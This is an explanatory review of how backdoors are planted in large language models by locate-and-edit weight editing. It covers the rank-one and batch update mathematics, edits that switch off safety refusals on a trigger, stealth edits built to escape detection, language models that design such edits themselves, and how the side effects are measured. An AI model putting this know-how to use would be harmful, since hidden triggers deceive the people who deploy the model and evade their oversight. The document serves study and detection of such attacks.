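# Backdoors inserted into large language models by locate-and-edit model editing, and what they cost the model

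## What an edited backdoor is and which costs can be measured

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The older way to plant one is to train the model on doctored examples. Since 2024, researchers have also planted backdoors in large language models without a training run, by calculating a change to a few weight matrices and adding it to them.

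The standard demonstration is harmless and uses a language model that labels sentences from film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) edited such a model so that one rare, meaningless string of letters in the review makes the answer "Negative". The edited model labels a glowing review "Negative" if it contains the string and "Positive" if it doesn't. Its weights now hold a hidden conditional policy, a rule of the form "if this condition holds, behave differently". Nobody sees the rule in normal use because the condition isn't met.

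The usual threat model is a tampered open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that somebody passes on as clean. In Li and colleagues' version, the attacker downloads a clean model from a public repository, edits it using a handful of examples, and uploads it as a competitive general-purpose model. Other people download it, perhaps tune it further, and build on it. The attacker then activates the backdoor by getting the trigger into a prompt. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends the scenario to insiders and compromised intermediaries at any point before deployment. In both cases the attacker needs write access to the weights. *DualEdit* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the limitations of its method, which cannot edit a proprietary model that outsiders reach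 only through an interface.

### The layer that gets edited

Language models of the transformer type read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one. The model turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a thousand or more numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer doesn't replace a token's vector. It adds to it:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

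Here $h^{l}$ is the token's vector after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the contribution of attention and $m^{l}$ that of the MLP layer, the feed-forward part of the block. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and every attention and MLP module reads from it and writes to it. Attention carries information between positions, so that the last token of a prompt can pick up something from a word far back in the text. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. Leaving out a normalisation step, it does this:

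$$k = \sigma(W_{in}\,h), \qquad m = W_{out}\,k$$

The first matrix widens the vector, typically to four times its length (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). A simple non-linear function $\sigma$ then acts on each entry, and the second matrix brings the result back to the original width. Locate-and-edit methods rewrite the second matrix.

One reason to look for a fact, or a backdoor, in the feed-forward layers comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. In that paper, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) noted that these layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and proposed reading them as a memory. In their account, each hidden unit has a key in the first matrix, which detects some pattern in the text so far, and a value in the second matrix, which pushes the prediction towards certain next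 words. The layer's output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how strongly its key is activated. To test this, they randomly chose 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers the pattern was often a shared last word, while in the higher layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows.

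The evidence on values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top predicted word matched the actual next word of its key's best example up to about 3.5% of the time, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower layers, the match was close to zero. Hundreds of memories were also active at once, and in at least 68% of cases no individual memory favoured the layer's top prediction. Entries in the store therefore overlap, and an edit can harm the model because a new entry may disturb old ones.

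The editing methods use a variant of this picture. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole vector $k$ that enters the second matrix as the key and the whole vector $m$ that comes out as the value, and the terms have that sense from here on. When the model reads the last token of "Space Needle", $k$ works as an address and $m$ as what the layer has stored about the tower. A trigger word also produces a key, which makes the "if" in a conditional policy easy to write. The model already computes a key at every token, so the edit doesn't need to add a test for the trigger and instead changes the value returned for keys of one kind.

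### From facts to triggers

Attackers could plant backdoors by editing weights directly in image classifiers before the method was used in language models. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes work from 2020 and 2022 that did this by changing weights by hand, with no poisoned data or retraining. The mathematics used to edit backdoors into language models came from research into where a model stores its facts.

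To find where a model stores facts, Meng, Bau and colleagues scrambled its representation of a subject's name, restored one internal state at a time, and recorded which restorations brought back the right answer. Across 1,000 factual statements, restoring the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, was especially effective at the last token of the subject. Their editing method, ROME, rewrites one such layer to change one fact at a time, for example so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris. Later in 2022, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, presented MEMIT, which edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. They used it to store 10,000 facts together in a model with six billion parameters.

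In March 2024, Li and colleagues treated a backdoor as an edit of this kind, with the trigger in place of the subject and the attacker's chosen output in place of the fact. They point out that the analogy is imperfect, because "Space Needle" means much the same thing wherever it occurs, while a trigger has to work in any review and its key changes with the surrounding text. They therefore stored several key-value pairs for one backdoor, taken from 15 examples.

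That work used plain text-completion models and mostly short, fixed answers. *MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, August 2024) used chat models and planted content within free text. JailbreakEdit (Chen, Zhang and Pei, February 2025) and DualEdit (Jiang and colleagues, June 2025) targeted safety-trained chat models, where the trigger is meant to switch off refusals. SteerEdit (Yin and colleagues, April 2026) targets an internal direction associated with compliance rather than particular opening words.

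In the most recent work, a language model designs the edit instead of a person. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) gave a general-purpose language model a plain-text description of a backdoor, a small set of labelled reviews and restricted tools, but no formula and no hint about which layers to edit. In 17 of 18 sessions it chose the last block of the network, far from the middle layers where ROME's procedure searches for facts. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) were stricter and let the editing model inspect the weights but never run the network it was changing. Of the five models tested as editors, only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three target networks. Both studies are borderline cases of locate-and-edit because the editor chooses its own method, but their measurements are among the most careful available.

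### What the experiments count

The main measure of a backdoor attack is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. A high rate is easy to get, since a model that answered "Negative" to every review would score 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore insist on reading it together with clean performance, which is the model's score on inputs without the trigger, and the false trigger rate, which is the share of those inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the model that always answers "Negative" would have a clean performance of 50% and a false trigger rate of 100%. Wang and colleagues also exclude from the success rate any input whose correct label is already the attacker's target.

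Each of these numbers should be compared with the unedited model's. Jiang and colleagues found that one safety-trained model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, complied with 33.55% of the prompts in one jailbreak collection before any edit and without any trigger. If an edited version complies with a fifth of those prompts without the trigger, it has not become less safe on them. Success rates from different papers are also not directly comparable, because the studies judge outputs differently. Classification tasks only require comparing labels. For free text, Qiu and colleagues searched the output for keywords, had GPT-4 check the failures, and reviewed by hand whatever still failed, while Jiang and colleagues relied on an automatic classifier.

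Clean performance is a task's usual score, such as accuracy for classification, exact match for questions, or word overlap with a reference for summaries. An average can hide changes. For example, if an edit makes the model mislabel a further 3% of positive reviews as "Negative" but corrects its labels on 3% of negative ones, accuracy on a balanced set does not change. Liu and colleagues therefore count errors in each direction separately. They also test strings that resemble the trigger, because the false trigger rate depends heavily on which untriggered inputs are tested.

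A measure of refusals should also cover safety fallback, in which an edited model begins to comply with a harmful request and then refuses. Jiang and colleagues report the share of outputs that open with an affirmative phrase and later turn to refusal or contrast. Yin and colleagues instead compute the gap between the share of answers that start out compliant and the share that a stricter rubric accepts as successful.

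Then there is fluency, how natural and unrepetitive the text is. The commonest measure is perplexity, which for a text of $N$ tokens is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Experimenters compute it on ordinary prose, often Wikipedia articles, and a sharp rise after an edit signals damage. But a model can score well on text that people wrote and still get stuck in loops when it generates its own. N-gram entropy detects such repetition. Experimenters count how often each pair and triple of neighbouring words occurs in the model's output and compute $-\sum_k f(k)\log_2 f(k)$ over the frequencies $f(k)$; repetition lowers the result. Li and colleagues use a third measure, the token-by-token cosine similarity between what the model wrote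 before the edit and what it writes after.

All of these measures are less sensitive than a human reader. In the ROME experiments on GPT-2 XL, n-gram entropy fell by about the same amount after ROME (from 626.6 to 621.9) as after a constrained form of fine-tuning (to 621.4). But 15 volunteers who compared the texts were 1.3 times less likely to pick ROME's as the more fluent. Meng and colleagues concluded that their method causes some loss of fluency that their metrics don't capture.

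### Four things "cheap" can mean

Some arguments about deceptive AI assume that a hidden policy costs a model something. A model that behaves differently when it is not being observed has to store both the second behaviour and the condition for switching to it, and one might hope that training would gradually remove them. Edited backdoors make part of this cost measurable, because an experimenter can compare the same model immediately before and after the edit. How much the model loses depends on the kind of cost, and the literature tends to group four kinds together under words like "lightweight".

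Installation is the effort of putting the policy into the model. Li and colleagues needed 120 seconds and 15 examples to install a backdoor in GPT-2 XL, whereas fine-tuning the whole model on poisoned data took more than two hours and 67,349 examples. Liu and colleagues' automated editor took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74 per run. These figures matter a great deal for security but much less for the argument about deceptive AI, where nobody installs the policy on purpose.

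Storage is the share of the weights that the policy occupies, and it is harder to measure than it seems. Li and colleagues' edit changed about 31 million parameters, roughly 2% of the model and the size of three of its MLP output matrices. But those matrices still perform their original function, so the policy hasn't used up 2% of the model's capacity. A rank-one edit (the product of one column vector and one row vector) can alter all of the roughly ten million entries in such a matrix, although 8,000 numbers describe the change completely. One of Liu and colleagues' edits changed only 6,144 parameters, or 0.0005% of the model. However, Wang and colleagues found that edits that changed fewer weights did not always preserve clean performance better.

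Run-time computation is the simplest of the four costs. A weight edit changes the numbers in a matrix but not its shape, so it adds no parameters and no computation per token. Yin and colleagues contrast this with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state while it runs and so requires a change to the surrounding software. Whether a backdoor needs extra computation does depend on the kind of trigger, however. The model already processes a rare word as part of its input, but evaluating a condition like "nobody is checking" might take substantial computation.

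The last of the four is the performance lost on other inputs, the only one that takes benchmarks and fluency scores to establish. A small measured loss may mean that the policy does little damage, or that the tests missed the affected inputs. Meng and colleagues warned early on that accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated facts is a poor way to detect damage, because spillover is most likely among close neighbours of the edited subject. Liu and colleagues saw similar spillover with triggers. Their editor's first attempts raised errors on strings resembling the trigger by 25 to 55 percentage points, and repeated correction reduced that increase to between 3.5 and 3.8 points. In the finished models, the average over seven general-knowledge and comprehension benchmarks moved by less than a tenth of a point.

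## The mathematics of writing one association into a layer

An edit must make a layer return a new value for one key, and it should leave the values for all other keys unchanged. ROME treats this as a least-squares problem with an exact solution, which can be used to calculate how much each new association disturbs the other values.

### The rank-one update

Let $W$ be the second matrix of an MLP layer, $k_*$ the new key and $v_*$ the value that the edited layer should return for it. The unedited layer returns $Wk_*$, so the edit has to supply the difference, called the residual:

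$$r = v_* - Wk_*$$

Many different changes $\Delta$ to the matrix would do this. In GPT-2 XL the requirement $(W+\Delta)k_* = v_*$ amounts to 1,600 equations, and the matrix has about ten million entries to satisfy them with. ROME picks the change that moves the layer's output least on the keys of ordinary text. If those keys are $k_1, \dots, k_n$, the total disturbance is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\Delta k_i|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^{T}), \qquad C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i k_i^{T}$$

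Up to a constant factor, the matrix $C$ is the covariance of the preserved keys, computed without subtracting the mean. It measures how large the keys from ordinary text tend to be along each direction in key space.

The best $\Delta$ can be found one row at a time. A row $d$ has to satisfy $d \cdot k_* = r_j$, where $r_j$ is the matching entry of the residual, and it contributes $d^{T}Cd$ to the disturbance. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

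$$r_j^2 = (d \cdot k_*)^2 \le (d^{T} C d)\,(k_*^{T} C^{-1} k_*)$$

so no row can contribute less than $r_j^2 / (k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*)$. It reaches that minimum when it is a multiple of $C^{-1}k_*$. Stacking the rows gives the update and its disturbance:

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}, \qquad \text{least possible disturbance} = \frac{|r|^2}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues derive the same update slightly differently. They assume that training has already made $W$ the best least-squares fit between the old keys and their values, and they look for the matrix that fits those pairs best while also storing the new one. A trained layer may not satisfy that assumption, but the update doesn't depend on it, because aiming to preserve the layer's current behavior gives the same formula.

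The numerator of the disturbance grows with the square of the distance between the old value and the new one. The denominator, $k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*$, depends on the key. Because $C$ is inverted, the denominator is larger when the key points in directions that ordinary text seldom uses, so writing such an association causes less disturbance. For a backdoor, the disturbance therefore depends on the choice of trigger. A common word or a broad topic probably shares more directions with ordinary text than a meaningless string of letters does, but this has to be measured for each model. Li and colleagues tested different triggers and layers in their BadEdit experiments.

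### An example in two dimensions

Suppose keys and values have only two entries, $W$ is the identity matrix, and ordinary text contains the key $(1,0)$ a hundred times and the key $(0,1)$ once. Then $C = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$. The edit should make the key $k_* = (1,1)$ return $v_* = (1,3)$. Before the edit, the layer returns $(1,1)$, so the residual is $r = (0,2)$.

The formula needs $C^{-1}k_* = (0.01, 1)$ and $k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_* = 1.01$, and gives

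$$\Delta = \frac{1}{1.01}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.02 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.02 & 1.98 \end{pmatrix}$$

Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix would ignore the statistics of ordinary text and give a second row of $(1, 1)$. Both edits store the new association exactly, but they disturb other keys very differently.

| | Weighted by $C$ | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the new key (1,1) | (1,3) | (1,3) |
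| Shift in output for the common key (1,0) | 0.02 | 1 |
| Shift in output for the rare key (0,1) | 1.98 | 1 |
| Total disturbance | 3.96 | 101 |

Weighting reduces the total disturbance by a factor of about 25. It does this by moving disturbance onto the rare key, which shifts almost twice as far as under the crude edit. A tester who sampled keys from ordinary text would draw the rare key once in 101 samples on average.

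Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text, and experimenters often measure an edited model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles too. Low perplexity on those articles confirms that the optimisation worked, but it is weaker evidence that the edit did little harm in general, because the method minimises change on this kind of text and allows it elsewhere.

The example also shows what kind of condition a rank-one edit stores. For any key $k$, the edited layer adds the residual multiplied by

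$$\frac{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

This fraction is 1 for the intended key, about 0.01 for the common key and 0.99 for the rare key $(0,1)$, which nobody meant to edit. It varies smoothly with the key, so the "if" in the conditional policy has no threshold at the edited layer. The sharp change in behaviour comes later, when the remaining layers process the shifted vector and the model outputs one next token. A string whose key resembles the trigger's receives part of the same shift, which would explain the kind of spillover Liu and colleagues saw on near-triggers.

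### From the formula to a working edit

The calculation takes $k_*$, $v_*$ and $C$ as given, and each of them is an approximation. The key for "Space Needle" changes with the words before it, because attention mixes them in. So Meng and colleagues put 50 short random texts in front of the subject and averaged the resulting keys. The edited layer returns $v_*$ exactly for that average. In a new sentence the key will be somewhat different, so the layer will add a somewhat different share of the residual.

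Meng and colleagues found the value $v_*$, which has no closed formula, by gradient descent, adjusting a stand-in for the layer's output until the model gave the new answer a high probability. A second term in the objective limited how far the model's predictions moved for a prompt such as "Space Needle is a", so that the model would still treat the Space Needle as a tower after an edit placed it in Paris. The "closed-form update" is only the last step of the procedure, and its exactness does not extend to the search for $v_*$.

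*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes $C$ as hard to compute exactly, though a random sample of inputs gives a reliable estimate. The estimate reflects only the sampled text, so it protects program code or text in another language only to the extent that their keys resemble those of the sampled prose.

The derivation also doesn't show how a disturbance of 3.96 would affect a benchmark score. The disturbance formula bounds the change in only one layer's output, and every later layer is nonlinear. A small change might alter which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, or later layers might absorb a large one.

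Single edits nevertheless work well in practice. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on their CounterFact dataset, which contains false facts that the model initially gives a low probability. Over 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. The edits leaked slightly to similar subjects, which have the most similar keys and should have kept their old answer. The share of prompts about these subjects on which the old answer was more probable than the new one fell from 78.1% to 75.4% in GPT-2 XL, and from 83.0% to 78.9% in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters.

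### MEMIT's batch edit

ROME's exact constraint becomes a problem when there are many associations to store. Requiring thousands of keys to return exactly the right values would probably produce conflicts or severe damage, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains. MEMIT drops the requirement and minimises a sum of two errors, one on the old associations and one on the new. Put the new keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K_1$ and their residuals as the columns of $R$. The update that Meng and colleagues derive is then

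$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ is the covariance of the preserved keys multiplied by a constant that sets the weight of the old associations relative to the new ones. The term $K_1K_1^{T}$ accounts for interference within the batch, which occurs when two new keys are similar and writing one also partly writes the other.

With a single new key, the batch formula reduces to the ROME update multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, where $s = k_*^{T}C_0^{-1}k_*$. In the two-dimensional example with $C_0 = C$, $s$ is 1.01, so the update adds only about half the residual. The layer then returns roughly $(1,2)$ for the new key instead of $(1,3)$, and the disturbance to the old keys drops from 3.96 to 1. A key in a rarely used direction has a large $s$ and gets nearly its full value, while a key in a crowded direction may get very little. MEMIT therefore balances storage against preservation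 and does not guarantee that any particular association is stored in the layer.

The method makes up for part of this shortfall by editing several layers. Meng and colleagues edited six consecutive layers in GPT-J. They first computed the vector the model should have after the last of the six. The first layer then supplied a sixth of the change needed to reach that vector, the next a fifth of what remained, and so on until the last layer supplied the rest. They ran the model again after each step, because changing one layer alters the keys that reach the layers above it. Each step solves its own least-squares problem, so the method does not solve for all six matrices together.

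The batch method handles large numbers of edits far better than repeated single edits do. After Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts from a question-answering dataset into GPT-J in one batch, the model answered 96.7% of the questions with the new fact. Its accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated questions was 26.6%, against 27.0% before. When they applied ROME 10,000 times in succession, accuracy on the unrelated questions fell to 0.9%. One likely reason is that ROME uses the same precomputed $C$ throughout, so later edits are not constrained to preserve earlier ones. A backdoor needs far fewer associations, and Li and colleagues used only 15 examples.

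### AlphaEdit's projection

MEMIT tolerates some disturbance to the preserved keys. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, aimed to remove it altogether. Suppose that the preserved keys, collected in a matrix $K_0$, leave some directions completely unused. A change to $W$ that responds only to those directions has no effect on any preserved key. Fang and colleagues compute a matrix $P$ that keeps the part of a key lying in the unused directions (the null space) and discards the rest. They then look for an edit of the form $\Delta P$, for which

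$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The objective no longer needs a preservation term because the projection already handles preservation. It consists of the error on the new associations and a penalty on the size of the edit. Fang and colleagues add a term, needed only for sequential edits, that protects the associations stored earlier. For a single first edit, their solution simplifies to $r(Pk_*)^{T}/(1 + k_*^{T}Pk_*)$. If the new key has no component in the null space, this expression is zero and the layer is unchanged.

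Taken literally, the guarantee would rule out most edits. Fang and colleagues estimated $K_0$ from 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia, while a key in GPT-J has only 16,384 entries, so one would expect at least some sampled keys to have a component along any given direction. The eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^{T}$ measure how large these components are overall, and Fang and colleagues note that they are rarely exactly zero. In their experiments they therefore treated every eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero. The equation above then holds only approximately, though the preserved outputs stay nearly the same.

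The two-dimensional example has no empty direction either, so an exact projection would allow no edit. If we treat the second direction as empty, the common key $(1,0)$ does not move, the rare key moves by 1, and the layer returns $(1,2)$ for the new key. Forcing it to return $(1,3)$ would cause a disturbance of 4, slightly more than the 3.96 of the ROME update. When the null space is approximate, projecting is slightly worse on average than weighting by $C$, but it protects the common keys much better.

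Keys outside the sample have no such protection, and published scores suggest that this matters. After 2,000 successive AlphaEdit edits to the eight-billion-parameter LLaMA3, Fang and colleagues measured a specificity of 67.88 on CounterFact, where the test prompts concern similar subjects. The unedited model scored 89.48, and the same model after MEMIT scored 51.56. On a second dataset, whose specificity test uses unrelated facts, AlphaEdit scored 32.55, against 31.89 before editing. The projection thus preserved unrelated facts but still allowed considerable change to facts about similar subjects, so a proof of preservation for $K_0$ does not guarantee that the rest of the model's knowledge is preserved. Two thousand edits are a much harsher test than one backdoor, and these scores give little indication of how much a single trigger would degrade the model.

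### How many numbers one edit takes

In GPT-J, the column vector of a rank-one edit has 4,096 entries and the row vector has 16,384, so 20,480 numbers specify the edit. The edited matrix has about 67 million entries, and the model has about six billion parameters. The numbers needed to describe the edit equal 0.0003% of the model's parameter count and take up roughly 41 kilobytes at the usual 16-bit precision.

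Of the 20,480 numbers that specify a single association, only the 4,096 in the column vector encode what the model should do once the trigger appears. The rest form the row vector, a multiple of $C^{-1}k_*$, which anyone with the original model, the trigger and the sample text can recompute. An update that writes $n$ associations has rank at most $n$, so it needs at most $20{,}480n$ numbers for each layer it changes.

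This simple structure can help others locate an attacker's edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes ROME's update in the same column-times-row form and uses that property to help identify the edited layer.

### Stealth edits and intrinsic dimension

A rank-one edit changes the layer's output for every input to some degree. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue that each such edit pollutes the model's internal representation of all inputs, which makes it hard to guarantee that the model will still perform well. They instead use the non-linear function between the MLP layer's two matrices as an on/off switch. They overwrite one hidden unit so that its row in the first matrix detects a single prompt and its column in the second matrix produces the desired response. They present the method mainly as a way to correct known errors,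 and call it a stealth attack when somebody uses it to plant a response.

The detector compares directions. The model's normalisation step places the vectors that enter the layer on a sphere, after some rescaling. Write $\varphi(p)$ for the resulting unit vector of prompt $p$ and $\tau$ for that of the trigger prompt. In the simplest version the hidden unit becomes active only if

$$\langle \varphi(p), \tau \rangle \ge 1 - \theta$$

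where $\theta$ is a small threshold. Geometrically, the prompt has to fall inside a narrow cone around the trigger. For any prompt outside the cone the unit's output is close to zero, and so is the edit's effect.

How often will an unrelated prompt fall into the cone by accident? Sutton and colleagues answer with a measure of how spread out the model's vectors are, called the intrinsic dimension. For vectors $x$ and $y$ drawn independently from a distribution $D$, it is

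$$n(D, \delta) = -1 - \log_2 P\big(\langle x - y,\, y\rangle \ge \delta\big)$$

With unit vectors and $\delta$ slightly below zero, the probability in this formula is the chance that two random prompts point in nearly the same direction. The rarer such pairs are, the higher the dimension. The definition is calibrated so that points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball have dimension $d$ at $\delta = 0$. Their main theorem then states that

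$$P(\text{a random prompt activates the edit}) \le 2^{-\frac{1}{2}(1 + n(D,\,\delta))}, \qquad \delta = 2\theta(\theta - 2)$$

The proof considers two random prompts. If both activate the detector, they lie in the same narrow cone and must be close to each other. The square of the chance that one prompt activates it therefore cannot exceed the chance that two random prompts are that close. If only one pair in a million is that close, at most one prompt in a thousand can set off the edit. The formula restates this in terms of dimension. For one version of the method, at layer 18 of GPT-J, Sutton and colleagues estimated a dimension of 16.7, far below the 4,096 entries in each vector. This gives a bound of about 0.2%.

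A companion theorem swaps the roles of trigger and test prompt. If the trigger is drawn from a random distribution with high intrinsic dimension, any fixed test prompt has an equally small chance of activating the backdoor. This bound applies to each prompt separately. At 0.2% per prompt, the bounds add up to 100% after about 500 prompts, so the theorem cannot guarantee that the backdoor goes undetected by a larger test suite unless the dimension is higher.

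Both theorems concern only the detector. They assume prompts are drawn at random from a stated distribution, so they do not cover a user who deliberately asks something close to the trigger. They also do not cover the loss of the hidden unit that the edit overwrites. Llama and Mamba models lack the bias terms that would hold the threshold, so Sutton and colleagues construct a substitute from a direction that is almost constant across prompts and treat the remaining error as negligible.

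Their tests used the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, GPT-J, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. They made 1,000 single edits from each of two fact datasets, at various depths. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt in the dataset activated a detector. Early layers had more false activations, as the theory predicts from their lower intrinsic dimension. On several thousand prompts from a broad collection of web text, 1,000 detectors had no false activations in Llama or GPT-J and a false activation rate of about 0.016% in Mamba.

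Sutton and colleagues also measured how well an edited model predicts the original model's answers to other prompts. In GPT-J, perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, rose by 6.8% on average after one ROME edit and by 0.08% after one stealth edit. Two features of the comparison favour the stealth edit. The comparison used layer 18, whereas ROME's default layer in GPT-J is layer 6. It also took no account of generalisation, although ROME edits are meant to work in new phrasings and a stealth edit is meant to work for a single prompt.

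On standard benchmarks, three edited copies of GPT-J scored almost the same as the original. Accuracy on a small set of science questions fell from 48.90% to 48.44%, and it fell by the same amount when Sutton and colleagues only set the hidden unit to zero. The loss therefore came from removing the unit, and the planted response had no visible effect on accuracy. Some of the other benchmarks could hardly have shown damage, because the unedited model scored only 12.6% on a test with up to ten answer options per question and 3% on a set of arithmetic problems.

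This experiment gives a more concrete measure of storage than the rank-one count. A stealth edit uses up one hidden unit, and GPT-J has about 459,000 of them (28 layers of 16,384 units each). One edited unit stores only one response to one prompt, which is much narrower than a policy that applies whenever some condition holds.

### Does an editor need to locate anything?

Sutton and colleagues found that their edits worked best about halfway through the model, where the intrinsic dimension is highest. ROME and MEMIT also target early to middle layers, but Meng and colleagues chose these by causal tracing, which involves scrambling a subject and restoring internal states. In GPT-2 XL, scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the single most influential state, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. When they then tried ROME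 at every depth, edits generalised best around layer 18. They took the agreement between the two results as evidence that they had found where facts are stored.

That agreement holds for averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked it fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knows and found that, for many of them, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. They then used ROME to overwrite each fact at each of nine layers, and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should succeed more when it is made at a layer with a strong tracing effect for that fact.

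A larger tracing effect did not mean a more successful edit. The correlation between the two was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% needs some care because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the influence of "layer" may come from the last one doing badly. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with measures of paraphrasing and of spillover to similar subjects, with GPT-2 XL, and with a second dataset. They also tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and changed the task to erasing a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the right answer from a scrambled subject. Across these combinations the layer explained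 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most with fine-tuning on scrambled subjects, the task that most resembles tracing itself.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a fact could be stored in many layers and happens to be stored in some of them. A strong enough addition to the residual stream at one depth can override what other layers contributed. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured something similar in the ROME paper, that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. On this reading, tracing shows where information flows, but an editor needs to know where an intervention will work. Tracing still helped by pointing to the last token of the subject and to the MLP layers, and edits there do work better on average. Hase and colleagues limit their claim to short English factual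 prompts and to models of up to six billion parameters.

Later work has partly dropped the search. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME to moral judgements, skips causal tracing and uses the default layer of an editing toolkit. Sutton and colleagues choose a layer by its intrinsic dimension, which they estimate from general text without tracing any fact. Liu and colleagues' automated editor nearly always chose the last block, where ROME did worst in Hase and colleagues' tests. The tasks differ, since a sentiment backdoor only has to make one label more likely at the end of the prompt, which a value written in the last block can do directly.

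There is less reason to use tracing for a backdoor than for a fact, because a meaningless trigger string has no stored association to find and overwrite. The edit must be made in a layer where the trigger's key is distinct from other keys and where a new value can still change the output. The evidence from ROME suggests that many layers meet the second condition.

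## BadEdit and the first measurements on classification and facts

A trigger's key changes with the surrounding text, so Li and colleagues adapted the MEMIT procedure to store the trigger reliably. Their version, BadEdit, writes many keys for a single trigger, writes correct answers alongside the planted ones, and applies the changes in several small steps. They also measured how these edits affect the rest of the model, and their measurements are much of the evidence that an edited backdoor does almost no harm to the model's other abilities.

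### Many keys for one trigger

An edit that stored only one of the trigger's keys might not respond when the words around the trigger change. Li and colleagues therefore took 15 short texts typical of the target task and inserted the trigger at a random place in each. Each text gave one key, taken at the trigger's position and averaged, as in ROME, over versions of the text with different words in front. For each key, they used gradient descent to search for the value that would make the attacker's chosen answer most likely. This gave 15 key-value pairs that all lead to the same answer.

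The keys also contain traces of the surrounding text, so writing them alone might push the model towards "Negative" for reviews in general. To counter this, Li and colleagues also took keys from the texts without the trigger and gave them values that favour the correct answer. With the subscript $b$ for triggered texts and $c$ for clean ones, the change to a layer is

$$\Delta = R_b K_b^{T}(C_0 + K_bK_b^{T})^{-1} + R_c K_c^{T}(C_0 + K_cK_c^{T})^{-1}$$

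where $K$ and $R$ hold the keys and residuals. Each half is a MEMIT batch update, computed as if the other half didn't exist. Li and colleagues split the problem because they considered it extremely difficult to optimise everything jointly. But once the keys and values are fixed, MEMIT's formula solves the joint problem too, by putting $K_bK_b^{T}$ and $K_cK_c^{T}$ into the same inverse. The joint solution limits how far the trigger's half spills over onto clean keys. Suppose that $C_0$ is the identity matrix, the triggered key is $(1,1)$ and the clean key is $(1,0)$. The separate formula adds two-thirds of the trigger's residual at the triggered key and one-third of it at the clean key. The joint formula adds three-fifths and one-fifth.

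The clean half of the edit also makes the damage harder to measure. Besides preserving the model's behaviour, its values make the correct answer more likely for most of the tasks, which amounts to a little training on the task. A clean score after the edit therefore combines any loss from the backdoor with any gain from the correct examples. Li and colleagues varied the layers, the triggers and the number of examples, but did not report an edit without the clean half, so their results can't separate the two effects.

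Writing all the texts in a single update made the backdoor less effective, which BadEdit attributes to conflicting information in the texts. BadEdit instead splits the texts into small batches and recomputes the values on the partly edited model for each batch. For one meaningless trigger string on a factual task, the success rate rose from 76% with two batches to almost 100% with five.

### Near-perfect success and almost no measured loss

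The main experiments used GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In each model Li and colleagues edited three consecutive layers, which they chose from Meng and colleagues' causal tracing results. They planted a separate backdoor for each of four tasks:

- SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, where the trigger should produce the label "Negative"
- AGNews, which sorts news items into four topics, where it should produce "Sports"
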